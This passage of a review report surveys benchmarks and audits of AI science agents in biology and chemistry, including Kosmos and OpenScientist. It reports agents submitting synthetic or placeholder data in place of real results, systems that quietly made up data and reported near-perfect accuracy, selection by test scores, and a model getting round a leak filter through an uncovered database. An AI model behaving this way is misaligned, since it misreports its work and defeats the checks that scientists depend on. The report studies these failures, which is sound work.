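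GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised model for the life sciences, passed 36.1% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.6%, GPT-5.4 20.7% and Grok 4.3 13.0%. On 171 tasks, no model passed even once. GPT-Rosalind's average mark was 57.6%, higher than its pass rate because many of its failed answers were partly right. On 109 tasks it earned at least half of the marks but passed fewer than one time in five. A busy reader could easily accept such answers, which Liu, Ho and colleagues suggest are scientifically plausible but miss a constraint, use the wrong evidence or leave a calculation incomplete.

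The models did best at explaining findings and connecting laboratory results to patients, and had more trouble with files and exact outputs. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with files or web links, and met only 46.9% of the criteria on genetic sequences and chemical structures. Compared with GPT-5.5, it improved most on explaining mechanisms and hardly at all (by 0.001) on constructing exact outputs. Scientists may find such a model's explanations more convincing than its predecessor's, even though the sequences it gives with them are hardly more likely to be right.

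OpenAI built the benchmark and made three of the five models. The models had to answer in a single reply, without the follow-up questions a scientist would normally ask. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since, so 36.1% probably understates what the best systems can now do.

### Repeating a whole study from raw data

Edison Scientific, which built the agent Kosmos, tests the analysis itself in *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026). For each of 20 published studies in computational biology, agents received the raw data, the research question and instructions on the methods. They had up to 24 hours to produce the tables and other data files behind the published results, 138 files in all. One task starts with sequencing data from worms that lack a particular gene. The agent analyses two kinds of RNA separately, then combines the results to find genes whose regulation changed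 in both.

A program compares each file with the original. For a table of gene activity, it multiplies three scores: how well the rows match, how well the columns match and how closely the values agree. The file passes if the product is at least 0.8. This is strict, because a table that scores 0.92 on all three has a product of 0.78 and fails. To choose the cutoff, Koch and colleagues asked experts to rate 25 files that agents had produced. The files that kept the main biological meaning of the originals averaged 0.80. Some of these must have scored below the average, so the benchmark probably fails some work that an expert would accept.

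Of the 13 models in the August paper, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, with an average of 0.48, meaning that about 48% of its files passed. Kimi K3 scored 0.47, GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 0.46, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.00. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.41, partly because it put files in the wrong format on three tasks, which is weak evidence about its skill in biology. By October 16, Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* page covered 20 models. Gemini 4 Argon led with 0.523, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 (run with a second model as a fallback) with 0.515 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 0.502.

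Models scored much lower on studies with more data, averaging 0.37 on those with less than 50 gigabytes of raw data and 0.10 on those with more than 100. The number of analysis steps had a less consistent effect. Files one step away from the raw data passed 30% of the time, files two steps away 44%, and files three or more steps away 24%. Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors accumulate over long chains of analysis, which fits the drop after two steps but not the rise from one step to two.

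A language model also reviewed every run for problems. The lowest-scoring runs more often stopped early, kept repeating a failed command, or submitted synthetic or placeholder data in place of real results. Submitting such data is the most worrying of these problems because it fails the comparison with the correct table in a benchmark, but nobody has that table in a new project.

BixBench3 specifies the method in its instructions, so it does not test whether an agent can choose a suitable one. It also does not grade the conclusions the agent draws from the data. An agent could reproduce every table and still overstate the findings in its report, or get a table slightly wrong and describe the result cautiously.

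Benchmark results can date quickly and depend on the questions used. According to *Speak to a Protein* (2025), leading models scored about 17% on the open questions in the first version of BixBench (2025), partly because of real weaknesses and partly because the benchmark was noisy. On a later set of 50 verified questions, a general coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% and Biomni Lab, a specialised biology agent, scored 88.7%. Newer models and cleaner questions both contributed to the rise, but the figures do not show how much each contributed.

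### Chemistry and laboratory hazards

Language models still perform poorly in chemistry. *ChemInsight* (2026) reports consistently low scores for the models it covers, including eight recent reasoning models, and argues that most chemistry benchmarks give a single score that hides why models fail. ChemBench (2025) compared models' stated confidence with the correctness of their answers and found the models of that time overconfident.

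In a laboratory, acting on an incomplete answer can injure someone. A survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame found that more than 10% regularly used language models for details of experimental design. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, tested whether such models can identify dangers. The benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. In each scenario, a model must list the hazards and predict the consequences of specific unsafe actions.

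The 19 models, which date from early 2025 or before, did fairly well on text-only multiple-choice questions about the rules. GPT-4o answered up to 86.6% correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 84.5%. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 85.9% on predicting consequences. When models had to list the hazards in a scenario themselves, the best score was 67.9%, by GPT-4o-mini. On average, the models listed 70% of the most common hazards but only 53% of the problems that come from using equipment or materials improperly.

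In one scenario, students heat flammable solvents in open containers. GPT-4o listed several reasonable ways a fire could start but omitted burns from hot containers and the health effects of breathing the vapour. A student who relied on its list would have been unprotected against those hazards. Zhou and colleagues found that models repeatedly focused on one dramatic risk and neglected the rest.

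The score for listing hazards is a form of recall that counts how many of the expected hazards a model names and deducts nothing for irrelevant ones, so longer lists tend to score higher. That explains why GPT-4o-mini beat the larger GPT-4o. When Zhou and colleagues limited every reply to exactly 3, 5 or 10 hazards, GPT-4o scored higher. They also gave the models passages from official safety guidance, which made most of them less accurate. They suspect the extra text distracted the models from details of the scenario.

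Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *LABSHIELD*, tested 33 models on laboratory scenes shown in images rather than described in text. They used a robot's cameras to record 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, the ventilated cabinet in which chemists handle dangerous vapours. The models first answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes. They then had to identify unsafe factors, explain the hazard and plan the robot's actions. In dangerous scenes, the correct plan was to stop, warn a person or refuse. The table shows percentage scores for several of the models.

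| | Multiple choice | Open answers | High-risk scenes rated too safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2 | 51.2 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.6 | 48.9 | 40.0 |
| o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 28.6 |

The models' scores fell by an average of 32 percentage points from multiple-choice to open answers. Part of the drop comes from a change of measure, because the multiple-choice score is the share of correct answers, whereas the open score averages several quantities, such as the overlap between the model's list of hazards and the experts' list. Two small models that scored almost nothing for planning also increase the average drop. GPT-5.2 fell by 23 points. But people fell by only 5 points on the same two measures, so most of the models' drop probably reflects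 a real weakness. GPT-5.2 also underestimated the danger in about a third of the high-risk scenes (right-hand column), which is the most alarming result and does not depend on the comparison between the two formats.

Some of the models' problems are visual. Sun and colleagues mapped which parts of an image the models attended to and found that they focused on opaque, high-contrast objects and neglected transparent glassware. Models also did better with sharper images and with views from the robot's wrist as well as its head. These weaknesses may shrink with better cameras and with models newer than those tested, the latest of which came out in late 2025.

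### What an answer key can and cannot show

An AI model does at least part of the grading in all of these benchmarks except BixBench3, where it only labels the failures. In SciConBench, two doctors who labelled the same facts for precision agreed only 69% of the time, which suggests the task is hard. The grading model agreed with each doctor about as often as the doctors agreed with each other. It matched the final labels, which a third doctor helped settle, 83% of the time for precision and 90% for recall.

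That is good enough to compare systems, because such errors partly cancel out over thousands of facts, but it is less reassuring for rare labels such as "contradicted". If the grader wrongly applied that label to 2% of the facts that contradict nothing, a reply with 53 such facts would have about a two-in-three chance of containing at least one mislabelled fact. The true error rate may be lower, but the finding that most replies contain a contradiction is much less reliable than the F1 scores.

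A grader can also be too lenient. In the LABSHIELD test, GPT-4o graded how workable each plan was and gave its own plans an average of 78.4%. When Sun and colleagues required the plans to match the experts' plans, only 32.9% of GPT-4o's passed. People's plans scored 88.4% and 85.4% on the same two measures. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues checked more than 200 of their grader's decisions on laboratory hazards and found no mistakes. Their grader had the easier task of checking whether a list mentioned hazards such as burns, rather than judging whether a plan was safe.

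Leaked answers raise scores, and blocking them takes constant work. In SciConBench tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used a Cochrane review's memorized identifying code to fetch the article from another database that the filter didn't cover. Jung and colleagues closed that route, but they accept that no filter can remove every earlier version of a review or every news story about it. In BixBench3, a language model checks each web page request and blocks those that could reveal the original results.

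The F1 score would be ambiguous even if the grading were perfect. A cautious agent whose statements are 90% precise but cover only a quarter of what matters scores 0.39, and so does a careless agent with 90% coverage and 25% precision. The cautious agent's report would leave a scientist uninformed, while the careless agent's could mislead. F1 also weights every fact equally, so reversing a review's main finding lowers the score no more than getting a minor detail wrong. Anyone choosing a system should look at precision, recall and the rate of contradictions separately.

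Finally, precision can be low because the answer key is incomplete. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) points out that a correct claim may count as wrong because the key omits it. An agent that finds a sound study the reviewers missed would lose marks on SciConBench, and one that uses a better statistical method than the original authors could fail BixBench3. The problem is greatest for new discoveries, because no key can contain them.

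## Experts re-check an agent's finished reports

Specialists can check a finished report statement by statement, even without an answer key. Kosmos, the agent that Edison Scientific released in November 2025, has had two such audits, one by its developers and one by outsiders.

### How Kosmos builds a report

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective, such as explaining why cooling protects mouse brains from injury. Kosmos then works in cycles, running up to ten tasks in parallel in each one. Some tasks go to an agent that writes code to analyse data, and others go to an agent that searches and reads papers. The results go into a shared record, which Mitchener and colleagues call a world model, and this guides the next cycle. Robin, an earlier agent from the same team, shared less information between its parts. An average Kosmos run includes 166 data analyses, with 42,000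 lines of code, and 36 literature searches that cover 1,500 papers.

Kosmos ends by writing up its main findings, with a citation for every statement. Readers can use the citations to see where to look, but they still have to check the statements themselves. An average report presents three or four discoveries with 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 in all. Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated way to reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

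### The developers' audit

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports that they considered representative and asked expert scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. For a statement about data, the expert redid the analysis. For a statement about the literature, the expert searched for papers that confirmed or contradicted it. For a synthesis statement, which interprets data and literature together, the expert read a summary of the relevant results and judged whether the statement was a reasonable inference. The experts did not see Kosmos's code or the papers it cited.

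| Kind of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The paper gives only percentages, but these counts are the only ones that match them and add up to 102. The intervals, calculated with a standard formula (Wilson's), show which true rates are reasonably compatible with so few statements. For synthesis statements, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. The gap between synthesis and data analysis is still probably real, because a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time if both kinds of statement were equally reliable. However, that calculation treats the statements as independent, and statements from the same report can share a mistake.

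Rodriques and Hinks (2025) wrote in Edison Scientific's announcement of Kosmos that 79.4% of Kosmos's "conclusions" are accurate, but the figure covers all statements, including routine ones such as the correlation between two chemicals. Most readers would take "conclusion" to mean something closer to a synthesis statement. Even at 79.4% accuracy, a report with 75 to 100 claims would contain about 15 to 20 that experts would reject, and nothing would show readers which ones they were.

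The experts were told to assume that the results underlying the synthesis statements were correct, so the 57.9% measures how often the reasoning was sound. If about 85% of those results hold up, and the two kinds of error are independent, only about half of the synthesis statements would be both well reasoned and based on correct results. But "refuted" means that the inference was unreasonable, which is a sign of overconfidence, so some refuted statements may still turn out to be true.

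The developers chose the reports and recruited the experts. If an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked again, which may have improved the ratings of some statements that would have confused an ordinary reader. The paper does not report how often the experts agreed with each other, and judgements like these can vary a lot, as the doctors' labels for SciConBench did. The audit also could not detect omissions. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to yield insight. The experts did not look at the citations, so the audit does not show how often a cited paper supports the sentence it is attached to.

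### Why interpretation fails most often

Two rejected statements from the report on cooled mice show the difference between an error in analysis and an error in interpretation. In the first, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between the chemical carnosine and a group of membrane fats in mice kept warm. The expert found that the agent had somehow mixed up the values for some of the mice, an error that anyone who redid the analysis could have caught. With the right values, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

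The second statement concerned the share of polyunsaturated fats within one class of membrane fats. This share was 31.0% in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos interpreted the difference as a sign that the brain remodels its membranes to keep them working in the cold. The expert did not dispute the figures but noted that untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%, and did not differ significantly from either group. The expert also doubted that so small a change would preserve membrane function. Rerunning the code would not have exposed this problem, because the error was in the interpretation.

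Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. A statistically significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce, but it may be too small to matter. The experts also noted that Kosmos tends to make claims that are too strong. To write a good synthesis statement, an agent has to consider other explanations and recognise what kind of question the data can answer. It can't take these judgements from the code or any single paper.

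Kosmos's main finding about the cooled mice was an overreach drawn from a good analysis. Cells can make nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, from scratch or recycle them from used parts. The cooled brains had less of these parts and more finished nucleotides, so Kosmos inferred that recycling had increased. The scientists who collected the data had reached the same conclusion in work they had not yet published, and Kosmos's estimates for the 15 leading chemicals matched theirs almost perfectly.

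Kosmos then tried to rule out the other route. It found no strong correlation between the finished nucleotides and the ingredients for making them from scratch, and concluded that new production did not explain the rise. But the dataset recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast it was being made or used. Mitchener and colleagues accept that the conclusion is not definitive, because settling the question would take measurements over time. The original scientists had been more careful, writing only that recycling "could support" energy conservation.

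The same thing happened in a study of heart scarring. Kosmos and human analysts each identified 32 proteins that might influence it, and 31 were the same. Kosmos then proposed a mechanism for the leading protein, in which a genetic variant disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule binds. But current databases of predicted binding sites list no such site at that position.

### Three hypotheses against random genes

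Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, conducted an outside audit of three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated about radiation biology. For each hypothesis, they built a null model by replacing the genes Kosmos had chosen with random ones and repeating the analysis thousands of times. They then counted how often the random genes did at least as well.

The first hypothesis was about p53, a protein that switches on protective genes after DNA damage. Kosmos proposed that a cell's baseline capacity to respond to DNA damage predicts how strongly its p53 system reacts to irradiation. This is intuitive, because cells that detect damage better might also respond to it more strongly.

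To test it, Nusrat and Nusrat used the same public dataset, which had complete measurements for four human cell lines. For each line, they averaged the activity of five damage-response genes before irradiation and the increase in activity of nine p53 target genes six hours after it. The rank correlation between the two averages was −0.40, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. If anything, cell lines with more active damage-response genes before irradiation showed a slightly smaller increase in p53 target gene activity.

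They then repeated the calculation with 10,000 random sets of five genes, and 75.6% of the sets produced a correlation at least as strong, whether positive or negative. Genes with no special connection to DNA damage therefore usually "predicted" the p53 response as well as the ones Kosmos had picked. The data gave no reason to prefer Kosmos's genes, although the biological explanation made the choice look meaningful.

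The number of cell lines explains most of this. There are 24 ways to order four cell lines, and 18 of them (75%) give a correlation of 0.4 or stronger in either direction. Even a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by chance one time in twelve, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. With so few cell lines, the test could neither convincingly support the hypothesis nor show that it is wrong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the result false, but "unsupported" would be more accurate.

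For the second hypothesis, which concerned 16 breast cancer cell lines, Kosmos proposed that the activity of the gene OGT before irradiation predicts how strongly one group of genes is turned down afterwards, and that the activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how strongly another group is turned up. The third was a set of 12 genes meant to predict how soon prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. Nusrat and Nusrat tested this set on 248 patients.

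| Claim | Result | Random genes doing at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Damage-response genes predict p53 response | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| OGT predicts the turned-down group | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| CDO1 predicts the turned-up group | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
| 12 genes predict relapse: order of relapse | Concordance 0.613 | 1.66% |
| 12 genes predict relapse: size of effect | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |

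The paper counts one false result, one uncertain result and one well-supported discovery, CDO1. That tally is a little generous, because OGT, which was half of the second hypothesis, did no better than many random genes.

Even the support for CDO1 is limited, because the test reused the data Kosmos had already analysed. About 39 of the 10,000 random genes matched or beat CDO1. If Kosmos found CDO1 by scanning thousands of genes for strong correlations, that search would produce a gene in the top 0.4% even if no gene had any real influence. Nusrat and Nusrat say that independent datasets or experiments would be a better test. They also note that their null models treat genes as interchangeable, although genes in the same pathway tend to rise and fall together.

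The paper is inconsistent about the 12-gene result. The abstract says that the genes do not capture a prognostic signal, then calls the result plausible but uncertain. The results section describes a "genuine signal", and the discussion lists the hypothesis among the failures. The two measures in the table support different conclusions. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher score relapses first. The 12 genes had a concordance of 0.613, which is better than guessing (0.5) and better than nearly all the random sets. The hazard ratio measures how much the risk of relapse rises with each one-point increase in the score, and many random sets had a hazard ratio at least as large as that of the 12 genes.

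The hazard ratio is the weaker basis for comparison here because its size depends on how widely a gene set's scores vary between patients. A set with a narrow range of scores can have a large hazard ratio without sorting patients any better. Concordance does not have this problem. "Uncertain" is therefore the fairest of the paper's descriptions, especially since random sets with enough genes related to cell division often predict cancer outcomes too. The 12 genes may only be a new way of measuring how fast a tumour grows.

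### Newer agents and audits

Edison Scientific has since replaced the system that both audits examined, which White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) call "Legacy Kosmos" in *How We Built Kosmos*. The original ran to completion from a single prompt, whereas its successor writes code for each step, discusses the approach with the scientist and takes feedback as it works. A scientist can now object to a weak interpretation before it reaches the report, which might reduce errors, but White and colleagues give no new accuracy figure. Edison Scientific also maintains a benchmark, BixBench3, but it checks data files rather than conclusions.

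*An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) had 15 experts rate manuscripts by four agents without knowing which agent wrote them. CoDaS, the agent the paper introduces, did best, averaging between 3.1 and 4.1 out of 5 on seven aspects of quality, while the others averaged between 1.3 and 2.6. Yet only 2 of the 21 expert reviews of CoDaS's manuscripts recommended acceptance, while 8 asked for minor revisions, 8 asked for major revisions and 3 recommended rejection. A score for a whole manuscript does not show how many of its claims are true, and experts can only mark down errors they can see in the text.

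*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) tests whether a checker can trace individual claims to their evidence. With a fixed budget for checking, 7.2% of the records for an agent called XCIENTIST remained unverifiable, compared with 41.8% to 58.6% for the other systems. GPT-6 Astra then searched more widely for evidence on the unresolved records. Of the 172 from the other systems, it found support for most (113), classified about one in five (34) as having drifted from their evidence, and could not resolve the remaining 25. These verdicts are uncertain, since human reviewers who checked 20 selected records kept only 14 of the labels.

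### An agent tested on shuffled data

The closest counterpart to the Kosmos audits is the evaluation of OpenScientist, a free AI agent that also analyses data and reads papers in repeated cycles. In *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) had specialists examine its work in four case studies. Several of them had also worked on the Kosmos paper. *Nature Medicine* published a later version with five case studies in November 2026, according to Frontier's *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026).

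One case used blood tests and brain scans from a study of Alzheimer's disease. OpenScientist at first read empty cells in the data table as zeros, so it counted people without a scan result as free of amyloid, the protein deposits typical of the disease. It also treated duplicate records as separate people. Roberts and colleagues ran the analysis ten times, correcting the data and the instructions as they found problems, and the final run picked the same best blood marker as the human analysts. The team knew the study well and had a human analysis to compare with, whereas a scientist with a new dataset might not notice such errors.

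As with Kosmos, OpenScientist's calculations were sound but its interpretation was weaker. It compared brain cells with and without the protein tangles found in Alzheimer's disease, and its figures for gene activity agreed closely with an expert's. But its explanation relied partly on a gene whose activity differed by only about 1%, because the difference was statistically significant. The cells came from just eight donors, and the analysis did not properly account for this. Treating many cells from one person as independent observations can make very small differences look significant.

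The most revealing case was about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that develops in stages. OpenScientist formed four hypotheses from one dataset and then tested them on two others. One contained 162 real samples. The other was a control in which Roberts and colleagues had shuffled the samples' disease-stage labels to destroy any link between gene activity and stage.

OpenScientist supported three of the four hypotheses in the real data. In the shuffled data, the number of genes that seemed to differ between stages fell from 6,653 to 582, and the agent noted that the signal was unusually weak. However, it attributed this to how the data had been processed and recommended another method "to recover biological signal", although the shuffled data contained none. The abstract says that OpenScientist distinguished true signal from the randomised control, but the discussion reports that some hypotheses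 still had statistical support after the shuffling.

The specialists seem to have overinterpreted one result themselves. OpenScientist had proposed that the second step of the disease brings the greatest change in gene activity, but rejected this because more genes changed at the first step, in both the real data and the data with shuffled labels. Roberts and colleagues treat this agreement as a replication and call the finding a genuine biological insight. Shuffled labels carry no information about the disease, so the shuffled data cannot confirm the finding. If more genes still change at the first step when the labels are random, the cause may be something unrelated to biology, such as the number of samples in each group, which could also explain the result in the real data.

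## Experiments on how agents reach unsupported conclusions

When Roberts and colleagues shuffled the disease stages, they tested OpenScientist as well as its hypotheses, because they knew in advance how a sound analysis should respond. Other researchers have built whole studies on this principle. They change the data, the instructions or an intermediate step and see whether the agent's conclusion changes as it should, or they search the agent's working files for things its report leaves out. Several of these experiments come from machine learning or physics, where a run takes few resources and the right answer is known. The kinds of error they expose may well occur in biology and chemistry too, but probably at different rates.

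### Removing or reversing the evidence

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran such a test on biological data. They took 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark on single-cell data, which record gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they edited one copy of the data to remove the evidence for the answer, for example by deleting the gene in question. In another copy, they reversed the evidence, for example by swapping two genes, so that the data supported a different option. They also made a harmless copy with the cells and genes reordered. They used a statistic chosen beforehand to confirm that each edit had the intended effect.

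The agents that ran on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. One question asked which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. An agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the dataset and chose it anyway as "the only option left". PECAM1 is the right answer, but the agent can't have learned that from these data.

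Zhang and Li therefore gave credit for a correct answer only if the agent also passed two tests. When the evidence was missing, the agent had to change its answer or say that the data were inconclusive. When the evidence was reversed, it had to switch to the option the evidence now supported. Only 41% of the answers earned credit. On ten of the tasks, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently read the data, but they often relied instead on what they remembered about familiar genes.

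The 41% figure is a little harsh on the agents. A biologist who found PECAM1 active in the wrong cell type would suspect swapped labels before doubting the textbook, and an agent that kept the textbook answer with a warning would get no credit for the reversed copy. The test is also small, because a simple statistic could settle only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions, and for four of those the original data did not support the official answer. Still, the result is a concern for new research. Scientists study an unusual tissue or mutation because the textbook may not apply to it, and when an agent puts a remembered answer next to a real analysis, the answer looks as if it came from that analysis.

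### Collecting results without using them

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains, most of them in chemistry and materials science. It is probably the study behind the 2026 Science News report *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, since the two match in theme and date. In one domain, the agent has to identify unknown metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents, heating the sample and watching for colour changes. The sample is limited, so the agent has to choose tests that distinguish between the remaining candidates. Other tasks, such as simulating how a crystal melts, mostly require following a known procedure.

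The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, each with two scaffolds, the programs that carry out a model's requests and return the results. For a sample of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence and so on, and marked which steps drew on which. In 68% of these runs, the agent obtained a result and did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26%, and checked one hypothesis with several independent tests in 7%. On 25 runs that people also labelled, they agreed with Claude's labels 95.7% of the time.

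Agents left results unused most often in the routine procedures (82%), where they did best, and least often where they had to test hypotheses (60%). Many of the unused results must therefore have been harmless, so the 68% is not an error rate. These figures are also hard to judge without the same figures for human chemists. The agents' inconsistency is more worrying. When they identified ions or worked out molecular structures from spectra, their chance of succeeding on every attempt fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

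Ríos-García and colleagues also started some agents partway through an earlier successful run. One or two good steps were enough to improve results on routine procedures, but results on hypothesis-testing tasks improved only when the agent inherited almost the whole solution. In a statistical model of success, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds cannot fix the problem. This conclusion is convincing for the two simple scaffolds in the study, but less so for a system like Kosmos, which coordinates many agents through a shared record. The language models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use evidence better.

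### How an early error spreads

An agent that rarely revises its beliefs is likely to carry an early mistake through to the end. Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, tested this by correcting an agent's mistakes. The agent, which ran on the open model Intern-S1-Pro, attempted 346 questions about proteins and failed 141. Other AI agents then checked its steps against the literature and the web and corrected false statements. The original agent resumed from the corrected step, with everything before it unchanged. If it now got the right answer, Feng and colleagues concluded that the false statement had caused the failure.

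Corrections fixed 65 of the 141 failures (46%). The most common mistake was to find the right evidence but connect it to the wrong answer, and correcting it worked in 33 of 68 cases (49%). Correcting a false fact worked in only 13 of 36 cases (36%). Feng and colleagues suggest that once an agent accepts a false premise, its later steps build on it. That is plausible, but with so few cases, the difference between the two success rates could easily be due to chance. The 46% may be too high, because the agent generated its later steps afresh and the system could try several edits, so some reruns might have succeeded without the correction.

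These tasks were biomedical, so the result applies more directly to this report's subject than most do. But each task was a single question, and corrections might fix a larger or smaller share of failures in a long project.

In a larger comparison of ten models, Feng and colleagues scored the severity of false statements in the agents' working steps. They conclude that models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. By default, however, their software scores only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so those scores can't show flaws in the reasoning behind correct answers. The missing-data test by Zhang and Li is better evidence that a correct answer can lack support.

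### Choosing what to test and what to report

An agent can also mislead through its choice of data, measures and results. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for this in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take machine learning research from an idea to a finished paper. They invented a task that the models could not have seen in training. In it, a program must learn a hidden rule that accepts some strings of coloured shapes and rejects others.

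Luo and colleagues tested how agents choose benchmarks by offering them 20 datasets of varying difficulty, under meaningless names and in random order, and asking for four. Agent Laboratory picked from the top of the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, so its choices were careless rather than biased towards easy data. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels until the prompt included the best previous score on each dataset. The share of its choices from the easiest group, which had the highest previous scores, then rose from 18% to 47%.

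They also gave Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 two equally valid measures of accuracy, and mislabelled some test data so that results looked better on one measure than on the other. They found no sign that either system deliberately chose the measure with the better results. When the instructions listed a particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when the other gave better results. The AI Scientist v2 often substituted measures that nobody had asked for.

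Luo and colleagues found invented data while testing whether the systems trained on test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, which should have limited accuracy to about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on test data, but in 5 of 20 runs The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the dataset or generated its own, and in four of these it reported accuracies of 97% to 100%. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, and its papers did not mention it. A news item reposted by Library Learning Space (2026), about Shah's talk at a research integrity conference, calls this "making up data". Agent Laboratory's logs give faster training or prototyping as the reason, which suggests an undisclosed shortcut rather than a plan to deceive, though readers are misled either way.

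The clearest fault was selective reporting. Both systems try several versions of an experiment, and a scoring component picks the one to develop or report. Good practice is to choose a version by its performance on training and validation data and use the test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave the component five finished versions, then the same five with the test results reversed, so that the version that did best in training now had the worst test score. The table shows how often the component picked the best and worst versions, judged by training and validation performance, in 200 choices per condition.

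| | Original results | Test results reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best version | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst version | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best version | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst version | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst version almost half the time once that version's test score looked good. If the component had ignored the test results, the two columns would be about the same.

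Biologists seldom divide their data into training, validation and test sets in this way, and newer agents may choose more carefully, so the percentages are weak evidence about biology agents. But a biology agent that runs many analyses on the same samples and keeps the most striking result will also tend to keep results that are due to chance, as may have happened with Kosmos and the gene CDO1.

### A right result with a wrong explanation

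Eulig (2026), in *Position*, studied agents that found a real pattern and explained it wrongly. The agents had to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, in a simulated light detector in ice, using only photon arrival times. Claude Opus 4.6 made 20 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro made four each. Eulig already knew that the particles can be distinguished by the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first one, which is higher for muons.

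In three of the five Claude attempts with open-ended instructions, the agent measured the share of photons that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event's own duration. At 10 metres, this share separated electrons from muons well, averaging 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents attributed this to electrons producing a more concentrated early flash, but their own data showed the opposite. The share of photons arriving within the first nanosecond was 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons.

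The measure worked for another reason. A typical electron event had 114 photons, while a typical muon event had 14. With so many photons, a few late ones stretched the electron event's total duration, so most of its light fell in the first quarter. At 25 metres, both particles produced only about four photons, and the measure averaged 0.51 for both. A check at 10 metres would have confirmed the result, but the explanation wrongly implied that the result would hold at other distances.

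Eulig calls this pattern "correct answer, wrong mechanism" and found it in 4 of the 20 Claude attempts and 3 of the 8 Gemini attempts. In another version of the task, Eulig put a false claim about the particles into the instructions. All five Claude agents rejected the claim after looking at the data. One then defended its preferred measure by claiming that muon photons spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds. An agent may correct a user's mistake without examining its own explanation as carefully.

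There were few attempts, and Eulig classified them alone. The paper claims only that the pattern exists, not how common it is. A five-step procedure instructing the agents to challenge their conclusions seemed to prevent the pattern in Claude (none of five attempts) but not in Gemini (both attempts showed it).

Eulig proposes a check that needs only the agent's own explanation. A reviewer works out what the explanation predicts in a setting the agent did not use as support, such as another distance, and compares the prediction with data from that setting. This check exposed four of the seven cases, and comparison with the known correct measure exposed the other three. Since Eulig designed the checks after finding the cases, the checks may do worse on new cases. They would also be harder to run in biology, where the new setting might be another tissue, dose or species and the data might require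 a laboratory experiment. The error probably carries over to biology more readily than the checks do, since Kosmos also proposed doubtful mechanisms from sound analyses.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong claim

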